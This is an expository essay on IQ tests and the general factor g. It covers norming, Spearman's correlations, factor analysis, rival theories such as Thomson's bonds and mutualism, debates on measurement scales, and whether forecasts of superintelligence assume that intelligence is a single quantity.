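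The number of correct answers means little by itself, since the publisher could raise everybody's total by adding easy questions. To give the total a meaning, the publisher tested a norming sample of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, whose sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the US census. An examiner compares each new person with people of the same age in that sample. In outline, if the person does better than a share *p* of them, then

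IQ = 100 + 15 × z(p)

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve with a share *p* of people below it, counted in standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people on a bell curve are within one standard deviation of the average. Someone who does better than half of their age group scores 100. Doing better than 84 percent gives a score of 115, and better than 98 percent gives 130.

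An IQ score therefore gives a person's position among people of the same age, not an amount of intelligence. The scores follow a bell curve because the conversion from ranks to scores produces one, not because researchers found that intelligence is distributed that way. The underlying ranking is ordinal in Stevens's classification of scales, which means it gives the order of people but not the distances between them. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and nothing in the procedure shows that the difference in intelligence between 100 and 115 is as large as the difference between 115 and 130.

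The same performance on an IQ test can earn different scores depending on the comparison group. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored adults of all ages against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. The average for people aged 85 to 90 was 77.8, which is better than only about 7 percent of the younger group. Against their own age group, the same answers would earn a score of about 100. The study compares different generations at one time, so ageing may not explain the whole gap, but the cause doesn't affect the arithmetic.

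### Spearman's correlations

A ranking like this would be of little use if people's results on different subtests were unrelated, because the total would be an arbitrary sum. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman published the first strong evidence that the results are related.

He measured the relation with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that one result predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one result that goes with variation in the other.

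At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman compared examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics with a ranking for musical talent and a test of how well the boys could tell two musical notes apart. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, all the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and telling notes apart to 0.83 between classics and French. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

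Spearman also realised that careless measurement hides correlations, and he worked out a correction. If two measures correlate at *r*, and repeated measurements of each agree with one another at *a* and *b*, then the correlation between the things themselves is

r / √(a × b)

To show that this works, he had a man and a woman each shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's results correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and the man's with the woman's at 0.52. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because they both aimed at the same bands.

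Spearman then drew a conclusion that went further than his data allowed. In a village school in Berkshire he tested 24 children's hearing, sight and sense of weight, and collected opinions on how clever and sensible they were. After correcting for error, he concluded that what the senses have in common is identical to what the kinds of intelligence have in common. But the samples were tiny, and one of his estimated correlations for the preparatory school was 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He acknowledged that his general law would need far more evidence before anyone could accept it.

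The positive manifold has held up in larger samples. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* analysed the scores of 930 Scots who had taken 14 varied tests at about age 70. A single component accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores, and every test contributed to it.

### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis works out how few underlying quantities could account for a set of correlations. In the simplest case one is enough, and psychologists call it *g*. This one-factor model treats each test score as a mixture of *g* and something particular to that test. The weight on *g* is the test's loading, and the model implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

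Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They should then correlate as follows:

| | Test B (0.7) | Test C (0.6) | Test D (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test B (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test C (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that comes from *g*. For these tests the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, so *g* accounts for an average of 43.5 percent of the variation. The remaining 56.5 percent is particular to the individual tests or is random error. The 39 percent in the Scottish sample comes from a slightly different method, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in both cases one factor accounts for much of the variation, though less than half.

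In practice psychologists can observe the correlations but not the loadings, so they calculate the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying A's correlations with B and C and dividing by the correlation between B and C gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of A's loading.

The same table provides a check on whether one factor is enough. The four tests can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same answer each time:

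0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

If tests C and D both required a good vocabulary, their correlation would be higher than 0.30 and the first product would be too large. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These are close enough to make a single factor plausible, but a sample of 22 boys is too small to be sure.

Factor analysis summarises correlations but does not show what causes them. An IQ score is only an estimate of a person's standing on *g*, based on seven particular subtests, and a different set of subtests would give a somewhat different estimate.

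### Three levels of ability

Spearman himself found that *g* doesn't account for everything. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, he calculated that 26 percent of what the members of each pair had in common was peculiar to that pair. Later psychologists found many such clusters, and the leading attempt to organise them is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes its three levels:

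- At the top is *g*.
- Below it are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), memory and processing speed.
- At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or remembering which items go together.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model grew out of more than a century of factor analyses, and that by the 2000s nearly all the major individual intelligence tests followed it, explicitly or implicitly. The WAIS-5, for instance, gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, as well as an overall IQ.

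Some of these abilities change differently with age, which is a good reason to score them separately. Scored against the norms for people aged 25 to 34, people aged 85 to 90 averaged 92 for verbal comprehension but only 73 for processing speed. Verbal scores were highest at ages 45 to 54, when speed had already been falling for decades. An overall IQ doesn't show these differences, so two people with the same IQ may be good at different things.

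The number of broad abilities is less certain. Winter and colleagues found that visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning declined almost in parallel, even though the WAIS-5 scores them separately. *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment* reports that independent researchers have questioned the five factors the publisher claims for the children's version of the test. Theorists also disagree about whether the top level is useful. In each dispute, both sides accept that the correlations are positive but disagree about how best to summarise them.

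### The case for the tests

Any measuring instrument should first of all give consistent results, a property psychologists call reliability. The reliability of the overall IQ on the WAIS-5 averages 0.97, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6 points. When 201 people retook the test after about a month, their two scores correlated at 0.93.

IQ is also surprisingly stable over a lifetime. In 1932 and again in 1947, Scotland gave nearly all its eleven-year-olds the same 45-minute test. Researchers later gave some of these people the test again. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* reports that scores at ages 11 and 79 correlated at 0.64 in both year groups. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* found a correlation of 0.72 between an individual IQ test at 11 and a reading-based test of ability at 77.

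A person's rank persists even as their score changes. In the younger Scottish group, the average score rose from 49 out of 76 at age 11 to 65 at age 70, then fell to 63 at 79. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) combined many studies and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between scores on repeated tests. The correlation was low for preschool children and consistently high from late adolescence onwards.

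Defenders of IQ tests rely most on predictive validity, meaning how well scores predict things that matter outside the test, because a test can be reliable and stable but still useless. For schooling, the correlations are high by the standards of psychology. *Type of High School Predicts Academic Performance at University* gives correlations between intelligence and academic performance of 0.60 to 0.70 in primary school, falling to 0.30 to 0.40 at graduate level. The usual explanation for the fall is that weaker students have left by then, and a correlation shrinks when the people in the sample are more alike. However, the earliest intelligence tests were designed to predict school success, so it is unsurprising that IQ scores do so.

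### Half a correlation or a third?

Job performance is a harder test of IQ scores, and psychologists have recently lowered their estimate of how well the scores predict it. For more than twenty years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traced the source of that figure.

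1. The US Employment Service had compared workers' scores on its aptitude tests with their supervisors' ratings in hundreds of studies. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation was 0.28.
2. Supervisors' ratings are inconsistent. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 and applied Spearman's correction, which raised the figure to 0.36.
3. Employers turn some applicants away, so the people they hire may be more alike than the applicants were. Hunter assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, and this raised the figure to 0.51.

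Sackett and colleagues reject the third step. The employers in these studies hadn't used the test scores to choose their workers. Hiring by another method could narrow the range of scores as much as Hunter assumed only if that method correlated with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlation they could find for any common method was about 0.50. They dropped the correction, added newer American studies and two European reviews, and got an estimate of 0.31.

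*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes this. It defends correcting for a narrowed range in studies of existing employees, and denies that the true figure is much lower than psychologists used to think. But part of the decline appears even before any correction. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with a total of 40,740 people. The uncorrected correlation was 0.16, well below the 0.28 that Hunter started from, and the corrected figure was 0.22.

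Even the lower correlations are useful to an employer with many applicants, but they are much less useful for judging one person. Suppose scores and performance both follow bell curves and you pick two workers at random. With a correlation of 0.51, the one with the higher test score is the better worker about 67 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.31, it is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

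### What the score leaves out

Squaring the correlations shows how much of the variation in each outcome goes with test scores:

| Outcome | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in primary school | 0.60 to 0.70 | 36 to 49% |
| Performance at graduate level | 0.30 to 0.40 | 9 to 16% |
| Job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 26% |
| Job performance, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 10% |
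| Job performance, studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% |

In every row, most of the variation is unexplained. Some of it must come from luck and circumstances. Some comes from qualities that nobody would expect an intelligence test to measure, such as the willpower, honesty and zeal that Spearman named in 1904. But some comes from mental abilities that the tests barely measure.

The WAIS-5's overall IQ is based on seven subtests. Every question is short, and an examiner can score the answer on the spot. None of the subtests requires a person to come up with an original idea, make a decision with incomplete information, or repair something broken. Such questions cannot test the kind of judgement a scientist needs to choose which problem to work on for ten years.

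In a study of hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, correlate with job performance at 0.42. Tests of job-specific knowledge correlate with it at 0.40, and tests of general ability at 0.31. Structured interviews correlate with ability tests at only about 0.30, so they must also measure something else that helps people do their jobs.

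Defenders can reply that a test can predict an ability without sampling it. Because of the positive manifold, people who do well on Block Design and Vocabulary also tend to do well at many things the test leaves out. This is a good defence of the tests as predictors, but they don't measure the abilities they omit, and they predict those abilities only as well as the scores correlate with them.

The tests are also least informative about the most and least able people. The WAIS-5's norming sample has 180 people in each age band up to 69, and 100 in each older band. Only about one person in 740 should score above 145, and only about one in 30,000 should reach 160. A band of 180 would therefore usually contain nobody above 145, and the entire sample of 2,020 would contain about three. Very high scores are therefore extrapolations, and an IQ test offers almost no data for comparing a machine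 with the best living specialists. The publisher also left people with intellectual disabilities out of the sample, so data on the lowest scores are limited too.

### Feynman's 125

A popular argument against IQ tests is that some brilliant people had unremarkable scores, and the usual example is the physicist Richard Feynman. According to Warne's *What Was Richard Feynman's IQ?*, his only reported score is 125, from a school test he took in the early 1930s, at about 15. That is roughly the top 5 percent, or one or two pupils in an ordinary class. Feynman came first in the 1939 Putnam competition, the leading American mathematics contest for undergraduates, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1965.

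The other standard example is a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in 1921. He selected about 1,500 children, most of them with IQs of at least 135, and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team had tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

Feynman's score may be a poor measurement. It came from a group test, and nobody now knows which one. *Richard Feynman's intelligence* (Khan, 2011) quotes the physicist Steve Hsu, who suspects that the test emphasised verbal ability over mathematics. Scores on group tests can also differ a good deal from scores on individual ones. *Associations of intelligence across the life course with optimism and pessimism* reports that the Scottish test, a well-made group test, had a correlation of about 0.80 with an individual IQ test. With that correlation,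 people who all score 125 on the group test would have individual scores with a standard deviation of nine points.

But the argument would fail even if all the scores were exact. Suppose that IQ correlates with scientific achievement at 0.5, which is generous, and that both follow bell curves. Consider people whose achievement is four standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 30,000 exceeds. Their average IQ would be

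100 + 15 × 0.5 × 4 = 130

with a standard deviation of 13. About 65 percent of them would fall below Terman's cut-off of 135, and about 35 percent would score no higher than Feynman did. So most of the great scientists would be "exceptions", even though the correlation is as strong as we assumed. High scorers would still be heavily over-represented among them, since about 35 percent of these scientists would score above 135, compared with 1 percent of the population.

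The absence of Nobel winners among Terman's children is no more surprising. Suppose one child in 500,000 in that generation grew up to win a Nobel Prize in science, and a child above the cut-off was 100 times as likely to win one as a child below it. We would then expect about 0.15 winners among 1,500 children above the cut-off. Shockley and Alvarez could come from the much larger group of children who scored below the cut-off, many of them not far below.

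Spearman had already answered this kind of objection in a footnote to his 1904 paper. He acknowledged that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually, but replied that a correlation is a tendency of a stated size, from which one can calculate how many exceptions to expect. A fair sample of outstanding scientists whose scores averaged about 100 would count against the tests. A few famous cases can't establish such an average, because people retell stories about laureates with modest scores and have no reason to retell ones about laureates who scored 150.

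The exceptions do refute some stronger claims. Feynman is a counterexample to the claim that nobody with an IQ below 135 can do great science, provided his score was accurate. He is also a counterexample to defining intelligence as the score, which would mean that a person or program scoring 150 must be more intelligent than a person scoring 125. A correlation among thousands of people can't establish that about any two of them.

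## Does the general factor show that intelligence is a real quantity?

An IQ score estimates a person's standing on *g*, which summarises the correlations among mental tests. *g* would be a better benchmark for machines if it were also a real quantity that caused those correlations. Whether it is a quantity and whether it is a cause are separate questions. Height, for instance, is a quantity, though it depends on many bones and genes.

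### A cause or a summary?

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts measures of a common cause with measures that only summarise. The readings of several thermometers carried from room to room rise and fall together because temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises figures that rise and fall together, but the index doesn't make companies profitable.

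Spearman thought *g* was like temperature, and suggested that its source was a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, its leading modern defender, proposed that the source was the brain's speed or efficiency. He compared mental abilities to two electric motors that do different jobs but run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow, although they share no parts.

On Jensen's view, then, *g* is a source of differences between people, not an ability that anyone uses. Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory* that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities and limits but no *g*, because there would be nobody to differ from.

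### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that tests can produce Spearman's pattern even when nothing is common to all of them. If someone throws a handful of dice, then leaves half of them on the table and throws the rest again, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions because they share half their dice.

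Thomson then invented a class of 36 boys who took ten tests. For each boy, he and his students threw 145 dice, and each test score was the sum of a particular selection of them. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, yet the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten similar tests that did have a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, so an experimenter would have needed more than 1,000 boys to begin telling them apart.

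Thomson had chosen which dice went into which test, and Spearman objected to the prearrangement. In Thomson's later version, chance does the choosing. Suppose the mind contains *N* independent elements, so that a person's strength in one tells you nothing about their strength in another, and suppose each element varies equally among people. If one test draws at random on a share *p*₁ of the elements and another on a share *p*₂, they will have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements in common. Their expected correlation is

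r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Two tests that each draw on half the elements correlate at √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. With ten such tests, only about one element in a thousand would be common to them all.

The formula has the same form as Spearman's. Four tests with loadings on *g* of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would have exactly the same expected correlations as four tests that draw at random on 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent of the elements, so the correlations can't distinguish the two cases. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, by Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), revived the model, and a follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about the brain.

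Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson renamed Spearman's theory. He argues that the share of elements a test draws on plays the same mathematical role as the test's loading on the general factor, and that elements that can contribute to any test are in effect small pieces of general ability. Tredoux is right about the algebra, and right that Thomson never explained what determines a test's share. But the two theories still describe different brains, because Spearman attributes the general factor to one thing that varies between people and Thomson attributes it to thousands.

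Jensen objected on empirical grounds to the idea that tests correlate because they share elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must share many elements, yet they correlate less than vocabulary does with arranging blocks. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates with it, which is odd if the two share elements. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Kovacs and Conway use the evidence from brain damage to argue against a different idea, that *g* is a single ability people use for everything. If John used the same ability for vocabulary and for rotating shapes in his head, an injury couldn't ruin only one of them. Neither argument rules out Jensen's battery, since one motor can break while the other runs.

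### Abilities that help one another

In a healthy lake, the water, the plants and the fish may all be in good condition because each supports the others, with no hidden factor behind them. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities develop in a similar way, which they called mutualism. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, each mental process *x*ᵢ grows at the rate

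dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first part is ordinary growth, at a speed set by *a*ᵢ, which levels off at a limit *K*ᵢ. The second part adds help from the other processes, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that process *j* gives to process *i*. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

The team simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew every limit independently. Without help between processes, the correlations were close to zero. When the processes helped each other, with each *M*ᵢⱼ set to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well. Nothing in the simulation corresponded to that factor. One simulated person might do well because a few limits were very high, and another because none was low.

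*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* provides some evidence from real people. It followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism described these changes better than *g* theory did. Because the two theories make different predictions about who should improve, this result is more informative than another table of correlations, but it covers only two abilities over a short time.

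### A bottleneck

In their process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests share some of the processes they use, but add that the most widely shared are "executive" processes, such as keeping attention on a goal and shutting out distraction. Remembering the last word of each sentence while reading a series of sentences requires much more of these processes than remembering a list of words, and it predicts intelligence scores better.

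In Thomson's model the elements add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Executive processes instead act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however large their vocabulary is. Kovacs and Conway (2019) use this to explain why mental tests correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers. High scorers are rarely held back by the bottleneck, so their results depend more on particular skills. A single score therefore describes the best human specialists less well than it describes other people, which matters when comparing machines with them.

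Process-overlap theory has had mixed results. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed an experiment that included several executive tasks. General speed on the tasks correlated moderately with reasoning scores, but the part of performance specific to executive processes correlated with them only weakly and inconsistently.

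### Shalizi's "statistical myth"

The best-known attack on *g* is the statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He points out that if all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, factor analysis must produce a general factor on which every test loads positively. This follows from the algebra, whatever produced the scores.

To show how convincing the result can look, he built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to all the tests. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variation in scores, and the scores passed a standard statistical test of whether one factor was enough. Over 1,000 repetitions with new random selections, the factor accounted for an average of 29 percent, close to the roughly one third he considers typical of real intelligence tests. He admits that the simulated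 scores fit one factor too well, since real batteries fail that statistical test.

Shalizi doesn't claim to have disproved a common cause. He writes that a watch stopped at 12 gives no evidence that it is noon, but it might be noon anyway. He does make a more aggressive claim, that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to and would not accept a test that didn't.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, refutes this claim. Several psychologists tried to measure separate abilities but still found positive correlations. The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test was designed by researchers who regarded *g* as an artefact, yet all of its 29 subtests correlate positively. In a study of twins raised apart, the twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries with different designers. All 861 correlations were positive, and the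 general factors from the three batteries were almost identical. The psychologist J. P. Guilford reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of his correlations were no different from zero, but he had tested mainly university students, whose abilities vary less than other people's. After a correction for this, the correlations were positive.

The positive manifold is a fact about people, and Shalizi was wrong to attribute it to the test-makers. His main argument still holds, because that fact has several possible explanations. Dalliard thinks choosing between them makes little practical difference.

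Another of Dalliard's points, about training, does bear on the choice. Practising one skill improves it but doesn't seem to improve others. In the simulation of mutualism described above, permanently raising the limit of one process would eventually raise every other process by about a sixth as much as it raised that one. Training studies have found little sign of this, though a few weeks of practice may not change anyone's limits.

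### Genes and brains

If *g* has a single cause, researchers might find it in the genome or the brain. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies put the heritability of intelligence at around half. In 2010 Claire Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated it at 41 percent at age 9 and 66 percent at age 17. Shalizi prefers an older estimate of 34 percent, which counts only genetic effects that add together.

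DNA studies have found many small influences on intelligence but no large ones. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the genomes of 269,867 people and linked 205 regions to intelligence, but a score based on their results accounted for at most 5.2 percent of the variation in intelligence in new samples. Another 2018 study, by James Lee and colleagues, reached 7 to 10 percent by also using data on education. Comparisons between siblings give lower figures, which suggests that the scores partly reflect family circumstances.

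Javier de la Fuente and colleagues reported in 2021 that one genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 percent of the genetic variation in seven mental tests, ranging from 9 percent for one test to 95 percent for another. This is good evidence that different abilities share genetic influences. But it doesn't favor Jensen's battery over the other explanations, because a gene could affect many of Thomson's elements, or could improve one ability that then helps the others. Shalizi also shows that the general factor in Thomson's model will look heritable if the separate elements are heritable.

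Brain imaging has produced a similar picture:

- Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 between total brain volume and *g* among thousands of volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. That is about 8 percent of the variation. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 for adults, or 16 percent.
- When Cox's team combined several measures of brain structure, they accounted for 5 percent of the variation in *g* in middle age and 14 percent in older people.
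- The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, accounts for about 10 percent, according to research that Kovacs and Conway cite.
- Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) predicted about 20 percent from patterns of activity in 884 people at rest. The useful information was spread across the brain.

These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. They show that *g* is related to biology, which would not be true if *g* were only a quirk of test design. But no known property of the brain accounts for enough of *g* to be what the tests measure, in the way that temperature is what thermometers measure.

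### Ranks and amounts

A quantity doesn't need a single cause. Stucchio makes this point in *P, a Statistical Myth*, a parody that applies Shalizi's argument to gas pressure. Pressure comes from more than 10^23 particles moving independently, yet engineers can't safely ignore it in a boiler. The parody is a good answer to anyone who thinks that many small causes make *g* unreal, though Shalizi didn't quite argue that. The comparison also shows that *g* lacks a law like the one relating pressure to force. If you double the area of a piston, the gas pushes on it with twice the force, and that law gives "twice the pressure" a meaning that anybody can check.

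Stevens's three kinds of scale differ in how freely we could have chosen other numbers:

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | More or less |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Equal differences |
| Ratio | A new unit only | "Twice as much" |

"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale, because the ratio between two scores depends on the average and standard deviation the publisher chooses. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 140 is twice a score of 70. If the publisher used an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead, the same answers would earn about 767 and 300, and the higher score would be more than two and a half times the lower.

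Equal differences in IQ need not be equal differences in intelligence either. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 IQ points, but the first covers 34 percentile points and the second only 14. Both scales put people in the same order, so the ranking is no reason to prefer one set of distances to the other.

Joel Michell argues that whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity is an empirical question, which psychologists should have answered before building instruments to measure it. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. By that definition, anyone who assigns numerals by a rule has measured something, so the question never comes up. Michell has called psychometrics "pathological science" because, he says, psychometricians assumed that mental attributes are quantities and then hid the fact that nobody had tested this.

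### What a test would look like

Testing whether length is a quantity is easy, because two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. Minds can't be combined this way, but in 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method that doesn't require it, called conjoint measurement. It applies when two attributes jointly produce a result. For an intelligence test, these could be a person's ability and a question's easiness, which together determine the chance of a correct answer. If both are quantities and their effects add, the order of the results has to obey certain rules.

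Here are some invented results, as percentages of correct answers:

| | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Middle group | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Strong group | 55 | 70 | 90 |

The ranking is perfectly consistent. The strong group does best on every kind of question, and every group does best on the easy ones. Now suppose that each result depends on ability plus easiness. The weak group does better on medium questions than the middle group does on hard ones (30 against 25), so

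weak + medium > middle + hard

The middle group does better on easy questions than the strong group does on medium ones (75 against 70), so

middle + easy > strong + medium

Add the two lines, and cancel "middle" and "medium", which appear on both sides. What remains is

weak + easy > strong + hard

But the weak group got 45 percent of the easy questions right, and the strong group got 55 percent of the hard ones. No numbers for ability and easiness can produce this table by addition. We can rank these groups on the test, but they have no amounts of ability that add to easiness in this way.

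Luce and Tukey called this rule double cancellation, and a full test of quantity requires other rules too. Real data contain chance errors, so a single violation in a small sample proves little. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff called this kind of measurement theory "the revolution that never happened", and psychologists have rarely used it to test whether intelligence is a quantity.

### Replies to Michell

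Defenders of the tests point out that useful measurement often comes before theory, as it did when Regnault compared thermometers. General factors from different test batteries agree closely, which looks like the same kind of success.

The agreement between intelligence tests is impressive evidence that they can rank people, but less impressive evidence that they can measure the distances between them. Publishers usually fit scores to a bell curve, so two tests that put people in the same order will tend to agree about the distances too, whether or not those distances are real. When Regnault compared thermometers, nothing guaranteed that their readings would agree, and he could discard those that didn't.

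A better reply comes from item response theory, which models the chance that a given person will answer a given question correctly. In the simplest version, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where *P* is the chance of a correct answer. The Woodcock-Johnson tests use a scale of this kind, on which each extra ten points of ability triples the odds of success on any question. Someone with a 50 percent chance on a question would have a 75 percent chance with ten more points and a 90 percent chance with twenty. Equal steps now have a meaning, and data can contradict it. The invented table above, for example, could not fit a Rasch model.

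Michell replies that a good fit still isn't enough to show that ability is a quantity. If people's answers contained no randomness, each person would get every question below their level right and every question above it wrong, and the results would show only an order. The equal steps in a Rasch scale therefore depend on the pattern of people's errors, and it is strange that a perfectly precise test would give less information about amounts than one with errors. A statistician can also stretch the ability scale and change the formula to compensate, and the new formula will fit the data just as well.

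Item response models test part of what Michell wants tested, so it is no longer fair to say that psychologists simply assume everything. There is strong evidence that people can be ranked on *g*, but the claim that *g* comes in amounts remains mostly unexamined. This conclusion is weaker than Cho's view that intelligence is not one-dimensional.

### What each answer would mean for a human benchmark

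Finding a single cause of *g* would help forecasters less than they might expect, because the reason some people score higher than others need not be what makes people intelligent in the first place. Suppose *g* turned out to reflect how fast signals travel in the brain. Signals travel far faster in computer chips than along nerves, yet pocket calculators, which have had that advantage for decades, are not generally intelligent.

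If one of the rival theories is right, *g* is an index whose weights depend on how human abilities happen to vary together. Shalizi ran a factor analysis on ten attributes of car models and found that the main factor was roughly the size of the car. That factor summarises cars well, but a helicopter's score on it would not be useful. An AI system may likewise combine abilities in proportions never found in a person. Researchers have found general factors among AI models too, but those factors also need explaining and may differ from the human one.

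If *g* only ranks people, employers and schools can still use it to compare them. A forecaster could at most say whether a machine ranked above or below a person, not how many years remained until machines match humans.

Even if intelligence is a real quantity, any one test would measure it only over a limited range. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39°C, where mercury freezes, and above about 357°C, where it boils. To measure temperatures outside that range, physicists needed other instruments whose ranges overlapped with mercury's, so that they could check one against another. Extending a scale of human intelligence to more capable machines would require a similar overlap, with tasks that measure the same ability in humans and machines.

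## Do Kurzweil and Bostrom need intelligence to be a single quantity?

There is good evidence that people can be ranked on *g*, but nobody has shown that *g* comes in amounts or that a scale built on differences between people extends to machines. Several critics think Kurzweil's and Bostrom's predictions assume both.

### The charge

In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vincent Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense", and that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. In a total order, every agent ranks above, below or level with every other, and if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Müller left out the sentence about Kurzweil and Bostrom when he revised the entry in 2026.

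Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made a similar complaint in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value, and even writes differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to answer that this was only a simplification, but he thought Bostrom's argument depended on it. Without it, Davis saw much less reason to expect machines to go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

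The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) went further, arguing in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He complained that Bostrom draws intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a single scale of intelligence is hard to build. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. To turn that into one number, somebody would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one matters, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different score.

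### Three agents and four abilities

Whether this matters depends on what a forecaster wants to claim. Here are some invented test scores, each out of 100:

| | Arithmetic | Writing | Planning | Reading moods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Machine A | 95 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Machine B | 98 | 85 | 80 | 90 |

One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well at everything and better at something. Machine B dominates both the person and Machine A, so it comes out ahead however we weight writing against planning. This comparison requires only an order within each column, so the scores don't have to be amounts.

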